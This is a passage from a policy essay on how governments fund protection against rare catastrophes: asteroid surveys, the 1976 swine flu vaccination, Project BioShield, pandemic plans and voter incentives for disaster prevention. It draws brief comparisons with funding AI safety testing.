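NASA's search for dangerous asteroids has a better measure than a score on a risk register. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids pass near Earth and count how many they have found, so Congress could require NASA by law to find a set percentage of them by a deadline. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin, mainly because the funding came late.

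### The first target

An asteroid passed close to Earth in 1989, and the next year Congress told NASA to study how to find such objects. The resulting 1992 report recommended a "Spaceguard Survey" to find 90% of Earth-crossing asteroids wider than 1 km within 25 years, according to NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). A smaller asteroid could devastate a region but probably wouldn't cause a worldwide catastrophe. Scientists thought at the time that an impact big enough to kill at least a billion people happened about once in a million years, an average of roughly 1,000 deaths a year.

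After fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, the House of Representatives called for a survey, and a second NASA report in 1995 cut the timetable to 15 years, but funding lagged. Carl Pilcher, then NASA's science director for solar system exploration, told a House subcommittee in May 1998 that asteroid searches had been getting $1–1.5 million a year because they had to compete with other research on scientific merit. Finding 90% of the large objects within a decade required searching about half the sky every month, and in 1997 astronomers made discoveries at barely a tenth of the necessary rate. NASA committed more than $3 million for 1998 and adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 km by 2008. Universe Today's *NASA Proposes to Search for Smaller Asteroids* reported that NASA had found about 60% by 2003.

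### From impact frequency to a 140-metre target

In 2002, as surveys were quickly finding the large objects, NASA asked a team of scientists whether it should also look for smaller ones. The team's 2003 study covers almost every step from probability to cost.

It starts with the number of potentially hazardous objects, those whose orbits come within 7.5 million km of Earth's. The number wider than D kilometres is roughly:

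N = 198 × D^(−2.354)

Each has about an 8.4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of impacts.

| Wider than | Hazardous objects | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 230,000 | 500 years |
| 140 m | 20,000 | 6,000 years |
| 1 km | 200 | 600,000 years |
| 5 km | 4 or 5 | 27 million years |

The team then estimated the damage for each size. An asteroid about 62 m across would flatten everything within 17 km, an area of about 1.8 millionths of the Earth's surface. If 6 billion people were spread evenly over the planet, the average impact would kill 11,000. Asteroids of about that size arrive at a rate of 0.0006 a year, which gives roughly seven expected deaths a year. Most such impacts would kill nobody, because they would happen over oceans or empty land, but a few would destroy cities.

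Adding up the figures for all sizes gives the number of people affected in an average year. The last column covers only the objects the team expected to still be undiscovered in 2008.

| Cause of harm | All objects | Undiscovered in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Blast from impacts on land | 61 | 51 |
| Tsunamis | 182 | 156 |
| Worldwide climate effects | 1,011 | 88 |
| Total | 1,254 | 295 |

The team knew much less about the damage from impacts than about their frequency. It assumed that an object 1.6 km wide would kill 10% of humanity and one 10 km wide would kill 90%, but nobody has observed such an impact. Under less and more pessimistic assumptions, the total for undiscovered objects ranged from 81 to 1,105.

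Finding an asteroid doesn't move it, so it may seem odd that a survey could cut the expected toll from climate effects from 1,011 to 88. But every asteroid either is or isn't on course to hit Earth in the next century, and once astronomers have worked out its orbit they nearly always learn that it isn't. Only the undiscovered objects still count as a risk:

Remaining risk = (1 − C) × F

C is the share of objects found and F is the expected toll from all of them. The survey saves lives in the rare case where it finds an asteroid that will hit, early enough for someone to deflect it. If none will hit, it only shows that people were already safe. Before the search begins, the expected benefit is the same in both cases, provided that deflection always works. The team assumed that it does and left its cost out of the calculation, although in 2003 nobody had tested a method. Leaving out the cost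 matters less than the lack of a test, because there is less than a 2% chance per century that anything wider than 140 m will hit and need deflecting.

To compare the telescopes' benefit with their cost, the team valued a statistical life at $1.6 million, a worldwide average scaled down from an American figure of about $7 million. At that value, 300 deaths a year represent an annual loss of $480 million, and eliminating 90% of that loss is worth about $430 million a year. The search systems that could do this within 20 years cost between $236 million and $397 million in total. Under the central risk estimates, every system the team considered paid for itself in its first year of operation.

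The tsunami row seems to overstate the benefit by counting everyone living where the water would reach as a death, although the team thought that perhaps 10% of them would die. Counting only a tenth of them lowers the benefit to about $220 million a year. Even the most expensive system would still pay for itself after two years of full benefits.

The team recommended finding 90% of the hazardous objects wider than 140 m because that would remove 90% of the risk from everything under 1 km. It left out long-period comets, which are hard to catalogue and account for only about 1% of the danger.

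The 140 m figure depends heavily on tsunamis, though. The study mentions an argument that waves from small impacts would break over the continental shelf before they reached the coast. If so, impacts on land matter more, and a survey could meet its target and still miss much of the danger. The study attributes nearly 60% of the remaining deaths from land impacts to objects smaller than 140 m.

### A law without the money

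Congress adopted the new target in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, which required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m wide by 2020. But the Act was an authorization, which doesn't itself provide money, and funding stayed at around $4 million a year. At that rate, NASA would have spent $60 million over the 15 years, about a quarter of the price of the cheapest suitable system in the 2003 study.

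| Fiscal year | Yearly funding | What NASA was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | $1–1.5 million | Research grants |
| 1998–2010 | $3–5 million | Searching for objects over 1 km, then over 140 m |
| 2011 (request) | $20.4 million | Looking for an asteroid that astronauts could visit |
| 2014 (request) | $40 million | Looking for an asteroid to move into lunar orbit |
| 2019 | About $150 million | Building a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid |
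| 2023 | $135.5 million | Building a space telescope |

The 2014 budget request doubled the money for asteroid searches. NASA explained the increase by plans to capture a small asteroid and send astronauts to it. The 2011 increase also came from a plan for human spaceflight. The 2014 request was the first after February 2013, when an 18 m object exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people. The airburst may have made the 2014 increase easier to defend. Hearings, studies and new goals followed visible events such as the Jupiter impact more reliably than money did.

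The next increase came from DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, which roughly tripled the programme's budget. Congress began funding it in 2017, before NASA had asked for the money. The Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to build, and The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* notes that DART solved that problem. In September 2022 the spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and changed its orbit. The test supplied some of the evidence for deflection that the 2003 study had lacked, though only for one asteroid and one technique.

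NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that by April 2025 NASA had discovered only about 45% of the objects wider than 140 m, half the proportion that the law had required by 2020. NASA had set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, but in 2025 the office still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and part-time staff. The audit also described a bias towards exploration within NASA and among scientists, which put planetary defence, with its practical purpose, at a disadvantage when it competed for money with scientific missions.

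NEO Surveyor, the telescope NASA now relies on to finish the survey, suffered from this bias. It will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find those that reflect little sunlight. NASA repeatedly passed it over as a science mission, and it moved forward only once planetary defence had its own budget line. Congress provided $142 million for fiscal 2022, but NASA didn't let the project use most of it, according to *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a paper by the Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group. The next year the project needed $174 million and got $90 million.

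The shortfalls raised the telescope's estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its launch slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028. The telescope should take 10 to 12 years to reach the 90% target, or until about 2040, two decades after the legal deadline.

The case for the search is also weaker at $1.6 billion than it looked in 2003. If undiscovered objects still account for half the risk from objects under 1 km, they would kill an average of about 100 people a year, a loss of $165 million at the study's value per life. The telescope would then need about ten years of full benefits to cover its cost, or somewhat less after adjusting for inflation. That is still a good return, but it depends on those uncertain tsunami estimates.

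### The asteroid that reached 3%

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 m wide, big enough to destroy a city but well below the survey target's 140 m minimum. Early calculations showed that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

NASA's rules require a formal warning when an object wider than 10 m has at least a 1% chance of impact. Asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, so NASA had to notify other parts of the US government and, as coordinator of the International Asteroid Warning Network, the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs. The probability peaked at 3.1%, or 1 in 32, in mid-February, which made the asteroid the most dangerous space rock ever discovered, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. By the end of the month, further observations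 had reduced the probability to almost zero.

In a false alarm, astronomers should expect the estimated probability of impact to rise before it drops to zero. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.3 million km long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km wide and takes up 1% of the line, so the probability of impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 km and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.1%. If another observation then shortens the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to zero. If the 3.1% figures are accurate, 31 out of 32 such cases end this way.

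The Moon remained a possible target, and the chance of impact rose to 4.3% before observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 allowed NASA to rule that out too. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km from the Moon, according to *Good news for the moon*.

NASA handled this largely with telescopes and staff it was already paying for. Its entire asteroid observation programme had a budget of $41 million in fiscal 2025. Nobody had to decide whether a 3% chance of losing a city justified a deflection mission, because a few more weeks of observation resolved the question for much less money.

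### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

Despite the scare, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's fiscal 2026 budget by 24% and its science programmes, which include planetary defence, by 47%. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reported that members of Congress objected at a hearing in May 2025. The administration also proposed cancelling a spacecraft's visit to Apophis, an asteroid bigger than the Empire State Building that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029.

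Congress rejected most of the overall cut. The law signed in January 2026 reduced the combined budget of the federal science agencies, mainly NASA and the National Science Foundation, by 2.1%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the administration again asked for a large cut, 23% of NASA's budget. The Planetary Society's *Missing funding data* points out that the request left out what NASA spent in the last completed year, so outsiders can't tell line by line which programmes would gain or lose. The fiscal year began in October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November.

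NASA's projections from May 2025 already showed planetary defence funding falling sharply after fiscal 2027, as work on the NEO Surveyor telescope winds down. From 2028 the budget would cover running that telescope and the ground-based searches, but not starting another mission.

### How far AI resembles an asteroid

Astronomers base their estimates of asteroid frequency on physical evidence. They count asteroids, correct for the ones their telescopes miss and compare the result with craters on the Moon. The 2003 team's estimate for smaller objects was within about a factor of two of other groups' figures. AI forecasters have no similar evidence that could settle their disagreement.

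However, the asteroid team didn't need precise estimates of everything. Its highest figure for the remaining toll was almost 14 times its lowest, and the search was worth its cost across nearly the whole range. An official can argue for a cheap AI programme the same way, by showing that it breaks even at any plausible probability. But she can't wait a few weeks for the probability to fall to zero, as NASA could with 2024 YR4.

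A completion target is harder to transfer to AI. Astronomers estimate roughly how many asteroids they haven't found from how often they detect known ones. If 60 of the 100 asteroids that a telescope detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 60% complete. AI testers could use the same method by having two teams search a model independently. If the teams mostly find the same dangerous flaws, they have probably missed few of that kind. But both could miss a kind of flaw that neither thought to look for, and they would have to repeat the count for every new model, whereas the asteroid population will hardly change in a century.

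A government could more easily count the share of leading models that it tests before release. This would measure how much work a testing centre does, not how much danger is left, but a target set in law would still let auditors show exactly how far behind the agency is. Auditors could do this for years under the asteroid law, although the funding did not follow.

Asteroid searches cost a few million dollars a year at first, and testing AI systems or funding a modest research programme is also cheap by government standards, so price distinguishes the two risks less than one might expect. The low price made the asteroid programme easy both to approve and to neglect. Its large budget increases came when the work also served another goal, such as sending astronauts to an asteroid or keeping a laboratory's engineers employed. But a halt to advanced AI could cost trillions, and planetary defence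 has no equivalent measure.

Nobody profits from leaving an asteroid on course to hit Earth, and the companies involved mostly gain from the spending. SpaceX, for example, has a contract worth about $100 million to launch NEO Surveyor and provide related services. AI developers may welcome a public testing centre, especially if it is voluntary and gives them useful information, but they have much more reason to resist once a bad result can delay a product.

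## Pandemics: large plans and repeated cuts

Governments have spent far more on preparing for pandemics than on looking for asteroids, though they know much less about the odds of a pandemic. Virologists often can't tell whether a new virus will spread around the world or disappear. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came.

### Swine flu, 1976

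In February 1976 a new strain of influenza appeared among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed about 450,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to the new strain. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that it had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. In 1976 David Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme there.

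*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the government's decisions, at the request of a later health secretary. The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, but they didn't discuss these figures and agreed only that a pandemic was possible. Officials then described the danger to one another quite differently.

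| Date | Who described the danger | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The advisers, privately | 2–20% |
| 13 March | Sencer, in a memo for the health secretary | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 March | A health official, to the health secretary, David Mathews | Probability "unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews, to the White House budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
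| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Mathews had treated a possibility as a certainty and combined two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If the advisers' range of 2% to 20% applied to each question separately, the chance of a severe pandemic was between 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02) and 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

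Mathews took the word "unknown" to mean a probability above zero, which made the danger seem more pressing to him. He thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected to mass vaccination. Nobody did, though one later regretted keeping quiet. Ford requested $135 million, and Congress provided exactly that amount within about three weeks.

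Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The government stopped them on 16 December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Vaccinated people seemed to be 11 times as likely to develop it, although their risk was about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. That autumn, doctors found only one case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs.

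### Whether the decision was wrong

The programme became known as a fiasco, but a decision to prepare for a disaster can be reasonable even if the disaster never happens. Some of the advisers eventually gave their probabilities anonymously for an academic study published the day before vaccinations began. In it, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion, and that buying and giving the vaccine would cost $1 per person, or about $213 million for the whole population.

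At a 2% chance of an epidemic, the expected loss is $120 million, so even a perfect vaccine would cost more than it saved. At 20%, the expected loss is $1.2 billion, and the programme is worthwhile if it prevents at least about 18% of the damage. The advisers' private estimates therefore fell on both sides of the break-even point. Using a probability of 10%, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best policy, but that a programme for adults aged 25 and over made economic sense if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. In a Gallup poll that August, 53% of Americans said they intended to get it.

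Even a very small chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 could have justified making the vaccine. A 0.04% chance of a million deaths comes to 400 expected deaths. Averting all 400 for $135 million would cost about $340,000 per death, or roughly $2 million in today's money. That is far less than the $14.2 million at which the Transportation Department now values a statistical life.

Injecting the vaccine before the virus had spread was harder to justify. At the death rate observed later, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100, a quarter of the deaths that the programme could be expected to prevent at those odds. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, didn't pursue the question. His staff feared that air travellers would spread the virus faster than the states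 could vaccinate people, especially since immunity took two weeks to develop. A stockpile wouldn't have saved much money, because the vaccine made up $100 million of the estimated $134 million cost. But it would have let the government wait for a second outbreak before exposing healthy people to side effects.

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg trace much of the trouble to advice without numbers. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to give Mathews or Ford a probability, because they thought it unprofessional to put a precise figure on a guess. Ford therefore had no basis for changing his mind as months passed without another outbreak, since a danger described as "possible" in March was still possible in July. If his advisers' estimate had fallen from 10% to 2%, he would have had a reason to reconsider.

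Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts for probabilities, mainly because two people who give different numbers then have to explain why. If experts refuse, officials can instead ask, as Alexander did, what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be. An official could ask the same question of someone requesting money for AI safety.

Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but maintain that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. They put the programme's cost at $137 million, less than $500 million in 2006 prices, while a pandemic could cost vastly more. That is a good argument for buying the vaccine, but it doesn't answer Alexander's question about when to use it.

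### Paying for protection without publishing a probability

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and led to another large programme. Few treatments existed for the most dangerous biological weapons, and Congressional Research Service (2006) attributes this to the lack of a commercial market. A company has little reason to spend millions on a drug that nobody may ever need. Under Project BioShield, the government promised to buy such products if companies could make them.

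President George W. Bush proposed almost $6 billion for Project BioShield in January 2003. Congress appropriated $5.6 billion that autumn, months before it passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004, according to HHS's *Project BioShield Annual Report to Congress*. The money was meant to last ten years, so companies didn't have to worry that Congress would drop the programme in the next annual budget.

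To spend it, officials had to go through several steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent is a "material threat" to the US population, serious enough to affect national security.
2. The Secretary of Health and Human Services assesses what the agent would do to public health and decides whether the country needs a drug, vaccine or other countermeasure.
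3. The health department identifies a suitable product, decides how much to buy, and considers whether a company could deliver it within a few years and whether it has other customers.
4. Under the original law, the president approves the purchase, and the health department signs a contract.

Officials don't have to publish a probability of attack at any stage. They decide whether an agent is a material threat, and a finding that it is makes countermeasures against it eligible for funding. This avoids a public argument over whether the chance of a smallpox attack is 1% or 0.01%, but it also hides a difference that could change the value of a vaccine a hundredfold. The finding doesn't determine how much to spend, so officials still have to choose the number of doses and negotiate the price.

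A finding also does not guarantee that anyone will produce a countermeasure. The government cancelled the largest early contract, $878 million for an anthrax vaccine, in December 2006 because the company had missed a deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. *CBRN Medical Countermeasures Stockpile Building Programs*, from BARDA, the federal agency that manages the purchases, counts nine contracts and 17 stockpiled products against six threats. Yet almost a decade after the Act, the government still had no countermeasures for many of the agents it considered most dangerous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

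The ten-year fund was safer than an annual budget, but Congress still cancelled some of the money and transferred some to other purposes, including pandemic flu. When the fund expired in 2013, Congress authorized another $2.8 billion over five years, an average of $560 million a year. It then appropriated only $255 million for the first year.

The Department of Homeland Security tried to calculate the odds of bioterrorism. Its 2006 assessment divided an attack into a long series of steps, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining it and releasing it, and gave each a probability. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that nobody should base decisions on the model until the department had fixed the model's flaws. The committee considered the model too complicated and poorly documented. It also objected that the model treated terrorists'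 choices as random events, when terrorists can respond to a country's defences.

Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of using pathogen A, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 40% chance of using pathogen B, which would kill 8,000. The expected toll of an attack is 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 8,000 = 9,200. A vaccine that prevents 90% of the deaths from A would lower this to 3,800 if the odds of each pathogen stayed the same. But an attacker who knows about the vaccine will choose B and kill 8,000, so the vaccine prevents 1,200 expected deaths, not 5,400.

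The same problem affects any estimate of how much a safety programme would reduce deliberate misuse of AI. The material-threat rule could cover a pathogen designed with AI, since the government could buy a vaccine against it. The rule would be much less useful for loss of control, because there is no equivalent product to stockpile.

### What presidents requested and Congress provided

Congress gave presidents most of what they requested for the earlier programmes, but it largely ignored the bigger plans that followed Covid-19.

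| Programme | Requested or proposed | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | $135 million | $135 million |
| Project BioShield, 2003 | Almost $6 billion | $5.6 billion over ten years |
| Pandemic influenza plan, 2005 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion in two instalments |
| Pandemic preparedness plan, 2021 | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years | No dedicated fund |
| 2023 budget | $88.2 billion over five years | None of the five-year fund |

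The 2005 request came as bird flu was spreading in Asia. Bush wanted the money mainly for vaccines, antiviral drugs and the capacity to make more of them. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion the following June.

The Biden administration's 2021 plan aimed to have a vaccine ready for testing or use within about 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. It included $24.2 billion for vaccines alone. The White House hoped to get the first $15–20 billion through a large spending bill, but the Senate never passed it, and the smaller law that replaced it in 2022 contained no pandemic fund.

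The 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion as mandatory funding, which would have bypassed the annual appropriations process. Congress didn't provide it, though agencies such as the CDC continued to receive their ordinary yearly budgets. The administration requested $20 billion in each of the next two years. More than half of the itemised cost of Shulman and Thornley's package comes from the unfunded $88.2 billion proposal.

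In 2025 the Trump administration took back money that the government had already awarded. In March the health department cancelled about $11 billion in Covid-era grants to state and local health agencies, although a court blocked the cancellations in states that sued. It later ended an award to Moderna worth more than $700 million for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic strains. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The department argued that these vaccines didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections and said it would support other kinds instead. But mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design and manufacture, and speed was central to the 2021 plan.

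An agency can therefore spend a different amount from the one enacted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies the 2027 bill, sets out several ways to track the difference. The bill would provide about $210 billion in base discretionary funding for the three departments and related agencies. They would have to report monthly on grants whose scheduled continuation was late, explain each delay, and consult the committee at least four weeks before announcing certain decisions on programmes it had singled out. Future budget requests would show each programme's authorized, enacted and proposed sums together.

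### Britain's well-known risk

For years British officials treated pandemic influenza as one of the gravest dangers facing the country. In 2019 they assumed that a reasonable worst case would kill 820,000 people. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain was ill prepared for a pandemic, although many people there and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared countries in the world.

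One reason was that officials had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2019 assessment had a separate scenario for new infectious diseases other than flu, but it assumed only 200 deaths. The health department had based that scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, like SARS, but spread as widely as pandemic flu. By June 2023 it had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK, over a thousand times the 200 assumed but well below the number in the flu scenario.

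Officials had therefore considered a death toll of that size, but not a disease that required large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation. Hallett found that planners treated widespread illness as inevitable and concentrated on coping with it. They also paid too little attention to the harm that measures such as lockdowns might do, and failed to connect their risk assessment to the equipment and skills they would need. National assessments repeatedly referred to a contingency plan for SARS, but the Inquiry asked for it and was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

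Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to prepare several scenarios for each pandemic threat. Preparing fewer scenarios saved some staff time before 2020, but the country then had to build a mass testing system during an emergency.

The government did have warnings. In 2016 it ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic. The final report concluded that the country's preparations were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Officials kept the lessons from local councils, the Inquiry heard, according to Peters, in *Lloyd*. When Covid-19 arrived, Scotland had yet to complete eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, including work on fitting protective equipment and expanding social care, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*

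An even clearer warning came from Northern Ireland's health department, which wrote in its 2018–19 risk register that poor planning might leave the health service unable to cope with an emergency. The warning was correct, but nobody had to pay for a solution, and the department told the Inquiry that it lacked the resources to do enough about the problem.

Hallett recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios and giving less weight to likelihood, because unlikely events can do enormous damage. This makes sense for emergency planners, who need to know what to do if such an event happens, but it is less helpful to a finance ministry, which needs the likelihood to work out what protection is worth. Hallett accepts that elected politicians must decide how to divide limited money, and does not recommend how much to spend on preparedness.

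### What another Covid-19 would cost

Policymakers can choose a sum by starting from the damage the last pandemic did. In October 2020, Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated its total cost to the United States in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, assuming that the country would largely contain it by the following autumn. Their calculations are in the *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*.

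| Kind of harm | How they estimated it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | The fall in official forecasts of GDP through 2030 | $7.6 trillion |
| Early deaths | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each | $4.4 trillion |
| Lasting illness | About a million survivors losing 35% of their quality of life | $2.6 trillion |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million people at $20,000 each | $1.6 trillion |
| Total | | $16.1 trillion |

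The mental health figure is probably the weakest, because it compares two different surveys and attributes the whole increase in symptoms to the pandemic, but it makes up only a tenth of the total. IFP's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) repeated the estimate with later data and again got about $16 trillion, with a range of $10–22 trillion.

Suppose a programme would lower the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. It breaks even at a cost of:

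0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

The later estimate's range gives $20–44 billion. If pandemics this bad happen about once a century, the yearly risk is 1%, and the programme would have to remove a fifth of it. The 2023 request comes to $17.6 billion a year, so it would break even if it cut the yearly risk by 0.11 percentage points, or about a ninth. The 2021 plan, spread over ten years, would break even at 0.04 points.

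Much of the money in those plans would limit the damage from a pandemic rather than make one less likely, since a faster vaccine helps after a virus has spread. By the same arithmetic, with a 1% yearly risk, a programme that costs $32 billion a year breaks even if it reduces the damage from $16 trillion to $12.8 trillion.

The return also depends on when the money is spent. Cutler and Summers estimated that $6 million spent on testing and tracing in 2020, during a pandemic, would prevent $176 million of harm, a return of about 30 to 1. If an official buys the same tests in an ordinary year, with a 1% chance of needing them before they expire, the expected return is about 30 cents per dollar. Laboratories and trained staff are a better purchase if they stay useful for decades or can also be used in ordinary outbreaks.

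## Why prevention is underfunded before a disaster

A government that buys few pandemic tests in an ordinary year may be making a sensible choice, since most will expire before anyone needs them. But there is good evidence that the United States waits too long to spend money on floods and storms, and how people vote seems to be part of the reason.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across about 3,100 US counties. For each county, they totalled federal spending over the previous three years on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences, then checked whether the president's party gained votes where spending had risen. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county's usual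 politics or climate could not explain the results.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, with roughly $27,000 of relief producing one extra vote. Only payments to individuals had this effect, not collective relief such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project began and ended within one president's term.

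Over the same period, relief spending in the three years before an election grew from $5.00 to $68.18 per person. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism. These trends fit the electoral incentive but don't prove it caused them.

To find out what preparedness was worth, Healy and Malhotra compared it with later damage. A 1% increase over two election cycles lowered damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%:

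- Extra spending: 1% of $670 million = $6.7 million
- Damage avoided: 0.105% of $47.0 billion = $49.4 million
- Saving per dollar: $49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37

Flood defences last longer than one election cycle, so Healy and Malhotra also count savings in later years. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, they estimate that each dollar spent saves about $15 in total, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. Budget decisions concern the next project, which would save less if the government funded the best ones first.

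Later work suggests that voters do want prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 American adults in 2021 whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first. Prevention got 69% and relief 20%. They also described to respondents governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. In real referendums, voters passed 82% of the disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all measures from legislatures. However, only 11 were on preparedness, and politicians may have timed some of them to follow a disaster.

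The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told people in the survey whether each governor had increased spending. Outside the survey, relief gets heavy news coverage, while few people notice a stronger levee. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, which may give them little reason to publicize what they did beforehand.

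Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence that voters reward preparedness spending more when it is publicised. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in counties with the programme than elsewhere, though the counties may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would be to publicise preparedness spending in randomly chosen counties and measure the effect on votes.

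### Rare events and frightening ones

Disasters that nobody has experienced are harder to publicize. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener contrasts them with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Fishing communities can watch the stock shrink and learn to cooperate. Wiener argues that societies mismanage rare catastrophes because they can't learn from experience in this way, and he considers this a better reason to act early than uncertainty.

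Wiener's explanation is partly psychological. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, so they tend to neglect dangers that have no precedent. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect he calls mass numbing.

He adds a legal cause, which he calls underdeterrence. The threat of punishment or lawsuits doesn't discourage people enough when a disaster would be too big for anyone to pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Left to itself, it has a financial reason to spend only 1% of what full protection would be worth.

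A vivid disaster can overcome neglect, at least for a while. In January 2005 experts were calling the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The following year, 64% of California's voters approved a plan to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

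Fear is an unreliable remedy for underfunding, because frightened people may pay little attention to how likely the harm is, a bias Sunstein calls probability neglect. They might pay as much to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk as a 1 in 1,000 risk, even though removing the second is worth 100 times as much. *High impact low probability events*, a review of the research, describes the usual result as too little preparation before a disaster and overreaction afterwards, when vivid images make people overestimate the chance of another.

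### Dividing a fixed budget

People can also misjudge how to divide money among several dangers. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave Americans an imaginary $100 million to divide among three independent threats to human survival. Humanity has to survive all three, so the chances multiply:

Overall survival = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

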